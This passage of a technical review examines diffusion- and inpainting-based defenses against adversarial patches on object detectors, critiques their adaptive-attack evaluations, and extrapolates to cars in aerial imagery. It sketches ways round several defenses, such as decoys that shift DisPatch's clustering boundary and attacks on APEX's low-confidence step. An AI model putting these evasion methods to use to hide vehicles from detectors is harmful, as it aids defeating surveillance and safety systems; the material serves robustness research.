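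## Regenerating the image to protect a detector from patches

The moderate noise that DiffPure adds does not obscure a patch, so Ma and colleagues designed DisPatch to regenerate the whole image with a diffusion model. DisPatch keeps the regenerated pixels only where they differ strongly from the originals. Ma and colleagues call it the first diffusion-based defense framework for object detection, although Wei, Kang and colleagues (2024) had already tested their purifier, DIFFender, on inputs to pedestrian detectors in *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model*.

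### Why a patch survives added noise

If DiffPure adds noise until half of the signal's variance remains ($a = 0.5$), a car that covers 90 pixels and differs from the road by 40 gray levels stands out from the noise by 3 standard deviations. A white patch element of 4 by 4 pixels on a black background differs from its surroundings by 255 levels and stands out by 8 standard deviations. More noise weakens both at the same rate, so the patch element always stands out 2.7 times as strongly as the car, and any noise level that hides the patch also hides the car.

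Wei and colleagues found the same conflict in ImageNet photographs. At noise ratios of 0.15 and 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the patch remained after purification. At 0.7 and 0.9, the purifier damaged the structure of the whole image.

Plain areas of color can also survive purification. *ODPure* (2026) describes a defense against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with a detector's training so that a trigger in the image causes errors. In one test on everyday photographs, an attack with a solid white trigger still succeeded 62.3 percent of the time after purification. According to the paper, the diffusion model may reproduce the white area as part of the scene.

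A patch may lose its effect even if it remains visible. In *DiffPAD*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) computed patches against an ImageNet classifier without accounting for any defense, and these cut its accuracy from 83.9 to 4.7 percent. DiffPure raised accuracy to 74.3 percent, close to the 76.4 percent measured with DiffPure on clean images, and JPEG did equally well. These patches existed only in software, so they could depend on exact pixel values that a printed patch could not reproduce. When Wei and colleagues used BPDA to account for DiffPure in the attack, accuracy on a different classifier was only 10.5 and 15.2 percent under two patch attacks. DiffPure's noise therefore disrupts fragile patches but offers little protection against an attacker who accounts for it.

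### Regenerating and rectifying

DisPatch uses an existing inpainting model, which cannot fill the whole image at once because it would have no visible surroundings to go on. Ma and colleagues therefore divide the image into 32 by 32 cells, colored like a checkerboard, and run the model twice. One run regenerates the white cells from the black ones, and the other does the reverse. If $m$ is 1 on white cells and 0 on black ones, and $G(x; m)$ is the model's output when $m$ marks the area to fill, the regenerated image is

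$$\tilde x = m \odot G(x; m) + (1-m) \odot G(x; 1-m).$$

The second stage, which they call rectification, decides which regenerated pixels to keep. It measures the difference in color at each pixel, $d_{ij} = \lVert x_{ij} - \tilde x_{ij} \rVert_2$, and blurs the resulting map to suppress random variation. It then applies k-means clustering, which splits the values of $d$ into two groups so that each value is closer to its own group's mean than to the other's. With $B = 1$ for pixels in the group with the larger mean and 0 elsewhere, the output is

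$$g(x) = B \odot \tilde x + (1 - B) \odot x.$$

The method needs no example patches or formula for what a patch looks like. It assumes only that a patch is hard to predict from its surroundings. But a patch wider than one cell remains partly visible in both runs, so the model can continue its texture. Ma and colleagues report that patch-like patterns are sometimes noticeable in the output but no longer affect the detector.

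The boundary between the two groups lies midway between their means, so it depends on what else is in the image. Consider an invented aerial tile in which road pixels have $d = 0.02$, vehicle pixels 0.12 and patch pixels 0.60:

| Share of pixels: road, vehicles, patch | Boundary | Pixels replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 97%, 2%, 1% | 0.31 | Patch |
| 98%, 2%, none | 0.07 | Vehicles |

When an image has no patch, the vehicles are the hardest part of the scene to predict, so DisPatch replaces them. Ma and colleagues argue that such mistakes are harmless because DisPatch replaces the region with new content instead of deleting it, but this is true only if the new content still shows a vehicle.

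An attacker could also raise the boundary by placing a decoy near the patch. If the patch has $d = 0.30$ and a decoy of the same area has $d = 1.20$, the boundary rises to about 0.61 and the patch passes unchanged.

### Tests on photographs of people

Ma and colleagues tested two convolutional detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, and one transformer, DETR, on the 288 test images of INRIA-Person, a set of photographs of people. AdvPatch is a standard patch for hiding people, NatPatch looks more natural, and AdvTexture covers more of the body, like printed clothing. The table gives AP at 0.5 IoU without a purifier and with DisPatch.

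| Detector | Clean | AdvPatch | NatPatch | AdvTexture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.910 → 0.934 | 0.498 → 0.903 | 0.707 → 0.840 | 0.747 → 0.873 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.963 → 0.965 | 0.510 → 0.932 | 0.713 → 0.906 | 0.598 → 0.818 |
| DETR | 0.945 → 0.954 | 0.656 → 0.932 | 0.877 → 0.925 | 0.871 → 0.909 |

DisPatch recovered most of the lost AP and raised it slightly on clean images. The detectors and the inpainting model were all trained on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs, so regeneration may have made the images more like the detectors' training data. Average recall, which also counts stricter overlap thresholds, rose less under attack, from 0.627 to 0.667, and fell from 0.718 to 0.705 on clean images, probably because the boxes fit less tightly.

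They also printed AdvPatch on a 12-inch square, attached it to a person and filmed the person indoors and outdoors. An attack counted as successful if no box on the person scored above 0.9, a high threshold that makes hiding easier. DisPatch lowered the attack's success rate from 80–100 percent to 17–26 percent for YOLOv3, and from 36–43 percent to 0–9 percent for Faster R-CNN.

DisPatch was less effective against patches that create false objects. APRICOT is a public collection of photographs of such patches, printed and placed in real scenes. Across three detectors, patches meant to produce a false object of any class succeeded in 42.4 percent of cases without a purifier and 24.8 percent with DisPatch. These attacks succeed if the detector reports any object at the patch's location, and the texture left after purification may be enough to cause that.

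DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card because the inpainting model needs only five denoising steps. Using fifty steps took 3.16 seconds and did not improve AP. Replacing the diffusion model with a masked autoencoder lowered AP by only about 1 point, so the protection seems to come from predicting each region from its surroundings rather than from diffusion itself.

### The adaptive attack on DisPatch

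For their adaptive attack, Ma and colleagues added a second term to the patch's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{DisPatch}}.$$

$L_{\text{attack}}$ is the original loss on the detector. $L_{\text{DisPatch}}$ is the average difference between the patch and its regenerated version, so a low value helps the patch avoid replacement. The table gives YOLOv3's AP for different weights.

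| $\alpha$ | AdvPatch, no purifier | AdvPatch, DisPatch | NatPatch, no purifier | NatPatch, DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.498 | 0.903 | 0.707 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.761 | 0.908 | 0.765 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.802 | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.864 |
| 5 | 0.857 | 0.904 | 0.826 | 0.868 |

As $\alpha$ grew, DisPatch marked less of the patches for replacement, but the patches also became nearly harmless to the undefended detector. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict, noting that the losses had not converged after 5,000 iterations and that the inner product of their gradients was almost always negative. The negative inner product is weak evidence, because it is normal when an optimizer balances two losses. At a minimum of $L$ the gradients cancel, so $\nabla L_{\text{attack}} = -\alpha \nabla L_{\text{DisPatch}}$ and their inner product is $-\alpha \lVert \nabla L_{\text{DisPatch}}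 \rVert^2$, which is never positive.

The larger problem is that the attack never optimizes the detector's loss on the purified image, $L(f(g(x')), y)$. It optimizes the patch to survive regeneration almost unchanged, but an attacker only needs the patch to fall below the clustering boundary or lead the inpainting model to draw something the detector misses. The paper does not report how the attack computed the gradient of $L_{\text{DisPatch}}$, whether it used BPDA, or how many random draws it averaged. It also reports no check for gradient masking. The adaptive attacks all did slightly less damage than the ordinary one, which is a warning sign because an attacker can always choose $\alpha = 0$, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as much.

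Attacking the whole DisPatch pipeline looks feasible because it runs its diffusion network only about ten times per image (five for each checkerboard mask), compared with about 100 times for DiffPure on CIFAR-10. An attacker could differentiate through all ten runs, replace the hard split between the clusters with a smooth one in the backward pass, and average over random draws. Until somebody tries this, the defended scores of 0.84 and above apply only to attacks that did not target the whole pipeline.

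### Purifiers that locate the patch before restoring it

DIFFender locates the patch before it regenerates anything. It adds noise to the image and removes the noise in a single step, once with a text prompt and once with an empty prompt. The two results differ most where the patch is, so DIFFender averages the differences over three repetitions, applies a threshold and widens the marked region slightly. A Stable Diffusion model then inpaints that region. Wei and colleagues tune the prompts, each a list of 16 numerical vectors, on eight attacked images and do not retrain the model.

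DiffPAD, a purifier by Fu and colleagues, shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height and restores the resolution with a diffusion model. The restored image differs most from the original inside the patch. Fu and colleagues extend the DiffPure error bound to patches, show that its first term grows in proportion to the patch's area, and use this to motivate a threshold that rises linearly with the image's average restoration error. DiffPAD estimates the patch's size from the number of pixels above the threshold, then slides a square window of that size over the image to locate the patch. The same diffusion model then fills in the square. The design assumes a single, roughly square patch, so if every car in a car park had a patch on its roof, DiffPAD would probably remove only one of them.

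Both groups ran their adaptive attacks only on classifiers. The table gives the percent accuracy of Inception-v3 on ImageNet photographs that it originally classified correctly. AdvP and LaVAN are patch attacks, run here with BPDA for 100 steps and with patches that cover 5 percent of the image.

| Purifier | Clean | AdvP with BPDA | LaVAN with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
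| Local gradients smoothing | 87.9 | 55.5 | 50.4 |
| DIFFender | 91.4 | 88.3 | 71.9 |
| DiffPAD | 94.1 | 90.0 | 88.3 |

The row for local gradients smoothing suggests that these attacks were weak, because Chiang and colleagues had reduced that defense to 14 percent or less by differentiating through it. DIFFender's results with another classifier, Swin-S, also suggest this, because accuracy was higher under adaptive AdvP (94.5 percent) than on clean images (93.8 percent). An attack that only moved a realistic sticker around, without taking the defense into account, did more damage than either adaptive attack, reducing accuracy to 53.5 percent with DIFFender and Inception-v3.

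In DiffPAD's test, BPDA treated the purifier as the identity function. This is a particularly poor approximation because once DiffPAD has located a patch, it discards those pixels and fills the hole from the surroundings, so small changes to the patch have almost no effect on the output. The attacker's best chance is to make the locator miss the patch, so a useful gradient would have to come from the locator.

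*Diffbias* (2026) also locates a patch and then inpaints it with the same diffusion model. Its locator tracks each region through the denoising steps to find unusual trajectories, with a score combining what the paper calls kinetic and potential energy. The abstract claims state-of-the-art results on INRIA, COCO 2017 and APRICOT without losing accuracy on clean images, but it gives no figures and mentions no adaptive attack.

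### Targets a few pixels wide

None of these papers reports a test on overhead images, so the effect on small vehicles has to be inferred. The most useful evidence comes from Ma and colleagues, who varied the number of cells in DisPatch's checkerboard. With a 16 by 16 grid, AP usually fell by a few points, because a larger cell can cover a whole object and the model then fills the space with background. In one example, the model visibly degraded a person's head and feet and a snowboard. They chose a 32 by 32 grid so that each cell would be smaller than what MS-COCO defines as a small object.

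That choice does not suit satellite images. On a tile of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each cell is 32 pixels wide, while a car at 0.3 m per pixel measures 15 by 6 pixels. If cars are aligned with the grid but otherwise randomly placed, 43 percent of them lie entirely inside one cell. When the model regenerates that cell, it sees no part of the car, so it will most likely fill the cell with road. If the car carries a patch, DisPatch may remove both, which hides the car as the attacker intended. In low-altitude drone images at 0.056 m per pixel, the same car is 80 pixels long and always extends beyond a cell, so the method is more likely to work.

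With a finer checkerboard of 64 by 64 cells, the three detectors lost 6 to 10 points of AP on clean images and 16 to 18 points under AdvPatch, because the scattered visible cells gave the model too little context. An operator could instead get smaller cells by cutting the image into smaller tiles and enlarging them. With tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, a cell covers only 8 pixels of the original, but a 4,000 by 4,000 pixel image needs 256 tiles and takes about 82 seconds to process, compared with 5 seconds for 16 large tiles.

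An inpainting model could also make the opposite error and invent a vehicle. For example, it could draw a car in an empty space in a row of parked cars, because the space looks like a place for one. None of the papers measures how often this happens.

Unfamiliar images make both errors more likely. Wei and colleagues tested DIFFender on 128 infrared images of pedestrians, all of whom YOLOv3 had detected before purification. With the version tuned for ordinary photographs, the detector missed 42.2 percent of the pedestrians without any patch present. The exact figure is doubtful, because with the same version it missed only 24.2 percent under one of the patch attacks. After they adapted the prompts with a few infrared images, the detector missed 7.0 percent without a patch, and two attacks that had hidden 84.4 and 89.1 percent of pedestrians hid 14.8 and 10.2 percent. Even on ordinary photographs,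 a reimplementation of DIFFender for *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) lowered average AP on clean images of people from 92.7 to 86.6 percent. An inpainting model trained on everyday photographs would probably need similar adaptation before it could restore vehicles seen from above.

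## Patch defenses for detectors compared under adaptive attack

DisPatch, DIFFender and DiffPAD are hard to compare because the designers of each chose their own patches, detectors and adaptive attack. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on eleven patch defenses, then adapted the attack to nine of them. All the targets were people in ground-level photographs.

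### How the defenses recognize a patch

Nine of the defenses locate the patch and then cover or refill it. The other two, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with a mathematical guarantee. Five of the locators show how much the methods vary:

- SAC (Segment and Complete) uses a U-Net to mark the pixels that belong to a patch. The U-Net trains on patched images, including attacks on itself.
- NAPGuard is a YOLOv5 detector with a single class, "patch". Its training loss steers it towards the high-frequency features typical of adversarial patterns, and a filter suppresses natural image features at run time.
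- PAD (Patch-Agnostic Defense) needs no training. It slides a window over the image and makes two heat maps, one of how little each region's content has to do with its surroundings and one of how much its image statistics differ from them. It combines the maps, applies a threshold that depends on the whole image, and uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network, to outline the suspicious region.
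- Jedi looks for regions of high entropy, which means many different pixel values in a small area. It discards scattered regions, and an autoencoder completes the outline of what remains. Jedi then fills the region from its edges inward with weighted averages of nearby pixels.
- NutNet splits the image into blocks and passes them through an autoencoder trained to reconstruct only clean images. It covers the areas that come out badly with gray.

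Jedi's measure has a simple form if it uses the standard definition of entropy. With $p_k$ for the share of a window's pixels that have gray level $k$,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A window with a single gray level has an entropy of 0 bits, and one with all 256 gray levels in equal amounts has 8 bits. A pattern of pure black and white has at most 1 bit, however irregular it is. Printing and camera blur would add intermediate tones, but an attacker could still lower the entropy by using large areas of a few colors.

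### Results under ordinary patches

Zheng and colleagues used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches, each computed against one of 11 undefended detectors. They scaled photographs from INRIA-Person and MS-COCO to 416 by 416 pixels and placed the patches meant to hide people on every labeled person. The table gives AP for people, in percent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The clean figures come from the benchmark's supplement. The last column gives the lowest AP for any hiding attack on any detector.

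| Defense | Clean | Patched, mean | Patched, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

The Zmask defense masks pixels that cause unusually strong responses inside the detector. DIFFender's figures may understate how well it works, because Zheng and colleagues had to rebuild it from incomplete code. They also changed local gradients smoothing so that it covers the regions it finds instead of darkening them, since patch designers already make their patterns smooth.

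The three best defenses perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet's worst result is much better than the others'. NutNet doesn't help every detector, though. YOLOv7 resisted the patches fairly well without a defense, with a mean AP of 65.14 percent, and NutNet lowered this to 63.66 percent. NutNet also reduced YOLOv7's clean AP from 95.58 to 87.20 percent, so the damage to harmless parts of the image probably outweighed the benefit of removing the patch.

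SAC and NAPGuard barely reduce accuracy on clean images because an image passes through unchanged when the locator finds no patch. However, both were trained on example patches, so they can miss an unfamiliar one even if the attacker hasn't adapted to them. Under AdvCloak, a rectangular pattern designed for clothing, AP was 4.17 percent with SAC and 64.14 percent with NutNet. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their larger collection, which excluded AdvCloak, its AP under that attack rose to 71.29 percent. SAC therefore failed largely because its training set was too narrow, which an operator can correct.

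Protection did not depend closely on how precisely a defense located the patch. NutNet gave the best protection with masks of only average accuracy, while NAPGuard's masks matched the true patches best. It also made little difference whether a defense filled the masked area with black, gray or inpainted content. Chen and Wei had found a large benefit from inpainting on traffic signs, perhaps because a patch on a sign hides more of what identifies it than a patch on a person's chest does. Vehicles seen from above may be more like signs in this respect.

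Zheng and colleagues also photographed printed patches from 3, 6 and 9 m. PAD did worse than many other defenses on these photographs because it often misclassified the people as patches and removed them.

### How the attacks adapted to each defense

Adaptive attacks on patch locators typically add a term to the patch's loss that is low when the locator misses the patch, as the attack on DisPatch does. Such an attack cannot reward a patch that the locator finds but that makes it remove the person as well.

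Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attack for each of the five defenses whose designers had published one, and they designed new attacks for the rest. The table lists the attacks on eight defenses and their outcomes.

| Defense | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | From SAC's own paper | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | From NutNet's own paper | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | From DIFFender's own paper | Less affected than NutNet |
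| Jedi and Zmask | From their own papers | Relatively robust |
| NAPGuard | Add NAPGuard's output to the loss | More vulnerable than PAD |
| Local gradients smoothing | Add a smoothness penalty | Bypassed |
| PAD | Make the patch resemble its surroundings | Largely unaffected |

The defenses rank differently under adaptive attack than under ordinary patches. SAC's training had already included attacks on its own U-Net, but this did not protect it. PAD kept most of its protection, while NutNet and NAPGuard, which had performed equally well against ordinary patches, were more vulnerable.

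Zheng and colleagues give two explanations for the defenses that held up: a complex or random defense makes the attacker's gradient hard to compute, and some defenses respond to properties that every effective patch must have, so a patch without those properties is harmless. Only the second would make the defense itself robust, because the first is a weakness in the attack.

### Hard-to-compute gradients

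PAD illustrates the problem with the first explanation. Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through SAM, so their attack did not use PAD's output to adjust the patch. Instead, it relied on making the patch more consistent with its surroundings to evade PAD. Chiang and colleagues had beaten local gradients smoothing by differentiating through its actual formula, but nobody appears to have tried the equivalent on PAD.

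Such an attack looks feasible. SAM is a neural network, so most of its operations have derivatives. The steps that select and cut out segments do not, but BPDA could approximate their gradients. An attacker might not need SAM's gradient, because PAD decides which regions are suspicious before SAM outlines them. If a patch stays below the threshold on the heat map, SAM would never outline it. A decoy elsewhere in the scene might also raise the threshold, as it could for DisPatch.

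Because PAD tends to mistake people for patches, an attacker might be able to design a pattern that makes a person or vehicle stand out so strongly that PAD blacks out the whole object. The defended detector would then miss the object, even if the undefended detector finds it easily. The benchmark's attack could not produce such a pattern because it optimized patches to blend in.

DIFFender's resistance to adaptive attack is also weak evidence of robustness. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the randomness of the diffusion model, which makes the attack harder to optimize. But EOT has worked against much longer diffusion processes than the single denoising step DIFFender uses to locate patches. Zheng and colleagues also reused the weak attack that DIFFender's designers had tried on classifiers. Under ordinary patches, DIFFender raised mean AP by 25 points and NutNet raised it by 46, so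 a smaller fall under adaptive attack doesn't necessarily mean that DIFFender detects more people than NutNet.

### Whether evasion weakens the patch

PAD's result also fits the second explanation. If a patch must differ from its surroundings to disrupt the detector, making it blend in will weaken it. Measuring how much of the adapted patch PAD still masks, and how well the patch works with PAD switched off, would help to distinguish this from a poor attack. If PAD still masks most of the patch, the attack has failed to evade the locator. If PAD masks little of it and the undefended detector still finds the person, evading PAD has weakened the patch. Even then, a better optimizer might find a patch that both evades PAD and disrupts the detector.

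Results for natural-looking patches give some support for a trade-off between evading a patch locator and weakening the detector. The benchmark included two attacks that produce pictures of dogs. Undefended detectors had a mean AP of 71 to 73 percent under these attacks, compared with 34 percent under the standard AdvPatch. SAC detected little of the dog patches, so AP with SAC was also 71 to 73 percent. It removed enough of the AdvPatch patterns to raise AP to 52 percent. The conspicuous AdvPatch was therefore still the stronger attack against SAC, even though SAC partly removed it. But a patch that has to look like a dog is more constrained than one that only has to evade a particular locator.

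Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, measured the trade-off more directly. SpaNN detects that an image contains a patch but does not remove it. It takes the responses of the detector's first layer and sums them into a single map $M$. Most earlier methods mark the strongest responses with one threshold, which an attacker can learn to stay under. SpaNN instead uses 20 thresholds, from 0 to 95 percent of the map's maximum:

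$$B_b(i,j) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ M(i,j) \ge \beta_b \max(M), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

For each threshold, SpaNN groups neighboring marked points into clusters, then records the number of marked points, the number of clusters and two measures of how spread out the clusters are. A small network learns from the resulting curves to tell patched images from clean ones. In a test on INRIA-Person with equal numbers of clean and successfully attacked images, SpaNN classified 90.2 percent of the images correctly, compared with 68.9 percent for Jedi and 65.9 percent for NAPGuard.

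Byrd Victorica and colleagues' adaptive attack weights SpaNN's score by $\gamma$ and the original attack by $1-\gamma$. As they raised $\gamma$, SpaNN detected fewer patches, but the patches' success against the undefended detector fell even faster. They conclude that SpaNN is robust, but the evidence would be stronger if they had counted the images in which the patch both works and escapes detection. Suppose a patch works on 40 percent of images and SpaNN misses it on 40 percent. These could be the same images or entirely different ones, so the attacker's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40 percent. SpaNN's thresholds and clustering also have no useful derivative, so the strength of the attack depends on how well it approximates them.

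The patches built to evade SpaNN also evaded Jedi and a similar method, Themis, whose detection rates fell well below those their designers had reported under their own adaptive attacks. This may undermine Jedi's good result in the benchmark, where Zheng and colleagues reused the attack from Jedi's paper, but the drop may partly reflect how Byrd Victorica and colleagues counted detections. They credited Jedi with a detection only if masking the suspicious region changed the detector's output, so Jedi may appear to miss a patch that is too weak to affect the detector. On patches that had no effect, this version of Jedi was right only 51 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

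NAPGuard's result does not have this ambiguity, because NAPGuard detects the patch itself. Its detection rate was unaffected until $\gamma$ reached 0.95, then dropped sharply. An attacker can therefore hide a patch from NAPGuard without optimizing the patch against NAPGuard, though at that setting the attack gives little weight to fooling the object detector.

### Training the locator against adaptive attacks

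If an adaptive attack can fool a locator, the designer can include that attack in its training. Xu, Xiao and colleagues, in *PatchZero*, did this with a segmentation network that estimates, for each pixel, the probability $d(x)$ that the pixel is genuine. Pixels below 0.5 count as patch, and PatchZero replaces them with the data set's mean color. With $M = 1$ for genuine pixels and $\bar x$ for the mean color, the output is

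$$g(x) = M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot \bar x.$$

The cutoff at 0.5 blocks the gradient, so Xu, Xiao and colleagues attack PatchZero with BPDA, replacing the jump with a smooth S-shaped curve (a sigmoid). SAC's attack had used the identity function there, which they consider weaker. With a sigmoid of steepness 10, for example, the slope is 2.5 for a pixel with probability 0.5 and about 0.18 for one with probability 0.9. The attack therefore concentrates on pixels near the cutoff, whereas the identity function gives every pixel the same weight.

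The locator first trains on patches that target only the classifier or detector behind it, because an adaptive attack would get random gradients from an untrained locator. Once the locator finds these patches reliably, each training step generates new BPDA attacks against its current weights.

One of the tests used aerial images, but for scene classification rather than object detection. RESISC45 contains 31,500 overhead images in 45 classes, each 256 pixels wide, and the patches covered 9 percent of an image. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. Masked PGD is projected gradient descent confined to the patch, with no practical limit on how much the pixels can change. Masked AutoPGD adjusts its step size automatically and limits the change to each pixel more tightly.

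| Defense | Clean | Masked PGD | Masked AutoPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| JPEG | 91.0 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial training of the classifier | 83.9 | 71.8 | 67.2 |
| PatchZero, attack on the classifier alone | 92.9 | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| PatchZero, adaptive attack | 92.9 | 81.2 | 76.4 |
| Perfect patch mask | 92.9 | 87.8 | 87.2 |

The last row replaces the locator with the patch's true outline, so it shows the best result possible from covering the patch. Under the adaptive attack, PatchZero scored 7 to 11 points below this limit, and it lost no clean accuracy. This is some of the best evidence for any purifier on overhead images, because the attack used gradients from both the locator and the classifier. The adaptive attack did more damage on ImageNet, where accuracy fell to 55.5 percent under masked PGD, compared with 81.4 percent for a perfect mask, even though the patches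 covered only 2 percent of the image.

The result is limited because the attacks in the test resemble those in training, and a different smooth substitute or a better search might do more harm. Detection is also harder to protect than scene classification. On PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday photographs with labeled boxes, even a perfect mask left a detector with an AP of 43.0 percent under masked PGD, compared with 49.2 percent on clean images. A patch that covers 9 percent of a RESISC45 image is also 77 pixels wide, far larger than one on a car in a satellite image.

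### Patches too small to locate

Two of the benchmark's best defenses, PAD and NAPGuard, did much worse on smaller targets. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, tested both on driving images, where pedestrians take up much less of the frame than in INRIA-Person. They optimized the patches against YOLOv2 alone, without accounting for either defense.

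They used a strict success rate, counting an attack on an image as successful only if at least one person has no box overlapping them at all. The table gives this rate before and after PAD, along with NAPGuard's AP for detecting the patches, all in percent.

| Data set | Average image size | Success before PAD | Success after PAD | NAPGuard's AP on patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA-Person | 631 × 647 | 23.3 | 18.0 | 99.5 |
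| KITTI | 1,234 × 373 | 38.4 | 50.7 | 58.2 |
| BDD100K | 1,280 × 720 | 60.0 | 57.3 | 50.9 |
| nuImages | 1,600 × 900 | 54.4 | 48.1 | 42.9 |
| A2D2 | 1,920 × 1,208 | 43.1 | 48.4 | 49.7 |

On KITTI and A2D2, PAD made the attack more successful. It often missed the patch or found only a small part of it, and it wrongly flagged background such as buildings as patches. NAPGuard also missed patches or drew boxes that were too small.

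Cao and colleagues attribute these failures to small objects, and suggest that both defenses do well on INRIA-Person because they were trained on it. Training can't explain PAD's results, since PAD requires none. The driving images also differ from INRIA-Person in content, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Placing the INRIA-Person photographs on a larger blank canvas and repeating the test would show how much of the drop comes from size alone.

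The same problem is harder in overhead images. A patch that covers 20 percent of a 15-by-6-pixel car has only 18 pixels, so it is about 4 pixels wide. A window that fits inside it holds at most 16 different values, which limits its entropy to 4 bits, and a larger window includes more of the car and road. Wang, Lau and colleagues found that PAD also failed to protect aerial car detection against an attack designed without regard to PAD, although the cars in their footage were not necessarily this small.

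Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, call this loss of contrast "signal dilution". To counter it, their purifier, APEX, first runs the detector with a low confidence threshold, such as 0.1. A patch that pushes a person's score below 0.5 usually still leaves a low-confidence box, and APEX crops the image to such boxes before it searches for patches. The patch on the small car fills about 0.002 percent of a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel tile but 20 percent of the crop.

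Within each crop, APEX combines two heat maps. One uses entropy and related statistics to find regions that stand out after blurring, which removes more contrast from natural textures than from the color blocks of a patch. The other marks abrupt changes in edge structure. SAM then outlines the patch, and LaMa, an existing inpainting network, fills in the outlined area. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested APEX with eight kinds of patch and five detectors, and report better localization and restoration than earlier defenses.

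The threat model gives the attacker full access to the detector and to APEX's code and data. Such an attacker could target APEX's first step, which assumes that a patch cannot push the detector's confidence below the low threshold. If no box remains, APEX has nothing to crop and the patch stays in the image. This attack needs only the detector's gradient, so the attacker can ignore SAM and the inpainting. The assumption is doubtful for aerial images. The attack of Wang, Lau and colleagues left cars with an average confidence of 0.14, so some may well have fallen below 0.1 even though the attack was not designed to evade APEX. An adaptive test of APEX needs to include attacks on the first step as well as patches designed to blend into the heat maps.

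### What a certified defense guarantees

A certified defense comes with a proof that no patch of a stated kind can succeed on a given object, whatever its pattern, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how good the attacker's optimizer is. But the proof covers only that kind of patch, and usually only some of the objects.

To obtain its guarantee, ObjectSeeker draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the image and, for each line, blacks out each side in turn. The detector therefore runs on 120 masked images as well as the original. If a patch lies entirely on one side of a line, one of the two masked images for that line does not contain the patch, so the attacker cannot influence what the detector finds there. ObjectSeeker merges duplicate boxes from the masked images and adds any new ones to the final output.

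ObjectSeeker certifies an object if, for every position the patch could take, the detector finds enough of the object in at least one masked image without the patch. It can run without knowing the patch's shape or size, but the proof must assume a maximum size, because a patch that covers the whole object leaves nothing to find. The proof also assumes a single patch. According to Byrd Victorica and colleagues, ObjectSeeker's designers showed that it can be extended to two patches, but this requires heavy computation and advance knowledge of the patches. The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects, not attacks that create false ones.

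DetectorGuard detects patch attacks that hide objects, but it does not recover the missing boxes. It uses a network in which each output depends on only a small part of the image, so a patch can corrupt only the nearby outputs. If this network finds signs of an object where the ordinary detector finds none, DetectorGuard raises an alarm.

Zheng and colleagues also compared the certified defenses with the others under one strong non-adaptive attack. With one patch, YOLOv3's AP was 32.2 percent without a defense, 69.2 percent with ObjectSeeker, 68.5 percent with DetectorGuard and 87.4 percent with NutNet. With two patches, ObjectSeeker was almost unchanged at 68.9 percent and NutNet fell to 84.0 percent. NutNet's lead was measured only under that attack, while a certificate would also hold against an adaptive one. But ObjectSeeker's 69.2 percent is AP under the same attack, and the share of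 people whose detection is certified could be much lower.

These settings would allow few certificates for small vehicles. Thirty evenly spaced lines across a 1,024-pixel tile are 33 pixels apart, more than twice the length of a car at 0.3 m per pixel. A line helps only if it crosses the car but not the patch, because only then can part of the car be visible without the patch. For a 15-by-6-pixel car aligned with the tile, with a 4-by-4-pixel patch at its center, such a line exists only about 37 percent of the time. Even then, the detector has to recognize the car from a piece at most 5 or 6 pixels long. Adding lines would reduce the spacing but would not make the piece larger. The guarantee also covers only a single patch, so it does not apply to a car park in which several cars carry patches.

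## Compression, patch masking and smoothing tested on aerial footage of cars

Zheng and colleagues ran their comparison on people photographed from the ground. Wang, Lau and colleagues ran a smaller one on cars filmed from above, placing SHIELD, PAD and randomized smoothing in front of the same detector. They wanted to show that ARMOR, their own training method, outperforms these defenses, so they had more reason to get good results from ARMOR than from the others.

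### The street and the patches

The footage comes from Du and colleagues, who filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building. Wang, Lau and colleagues trained on the first 780 images and tested on the last 63, with cars as the only class. Both sets show the same street from the same place, so a detector trained on the first has already seen the background of the second.

The tests used two versions of the YOLOv3 detector. The undefended version was trained on COWC, a public collection of overhead images of cars, and not on any images of the street. The fine-tuned version started from the same weights and was trained further on the 780 street images, with simulated snow, rain, fog and lighting changes. All the purifiers processed images before they reached the fine-tuned detector.

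The attack also follows Du and colleagues. It searches for a single pattern $P$ that hides any car in the scene when it lies on the roof, by minimizing

$$L(P) = \max_k s_k + 0.01\,N(P) + 2.5\,V(P).$$

Here $s_k$ is the objectness of the $k$-th box, and $N$ is the usual penalty for unprintable colors. The smoothness penalty $V$ adds up the absolute differences between neighboring elements of the pattern. In a row of eight elements, a pattern that alternates between 0 and 1 adds 7, while a smooth ramp from 0 to 1 adds 1. The penalty therefore steers the search toward broad, gradual areas of color.

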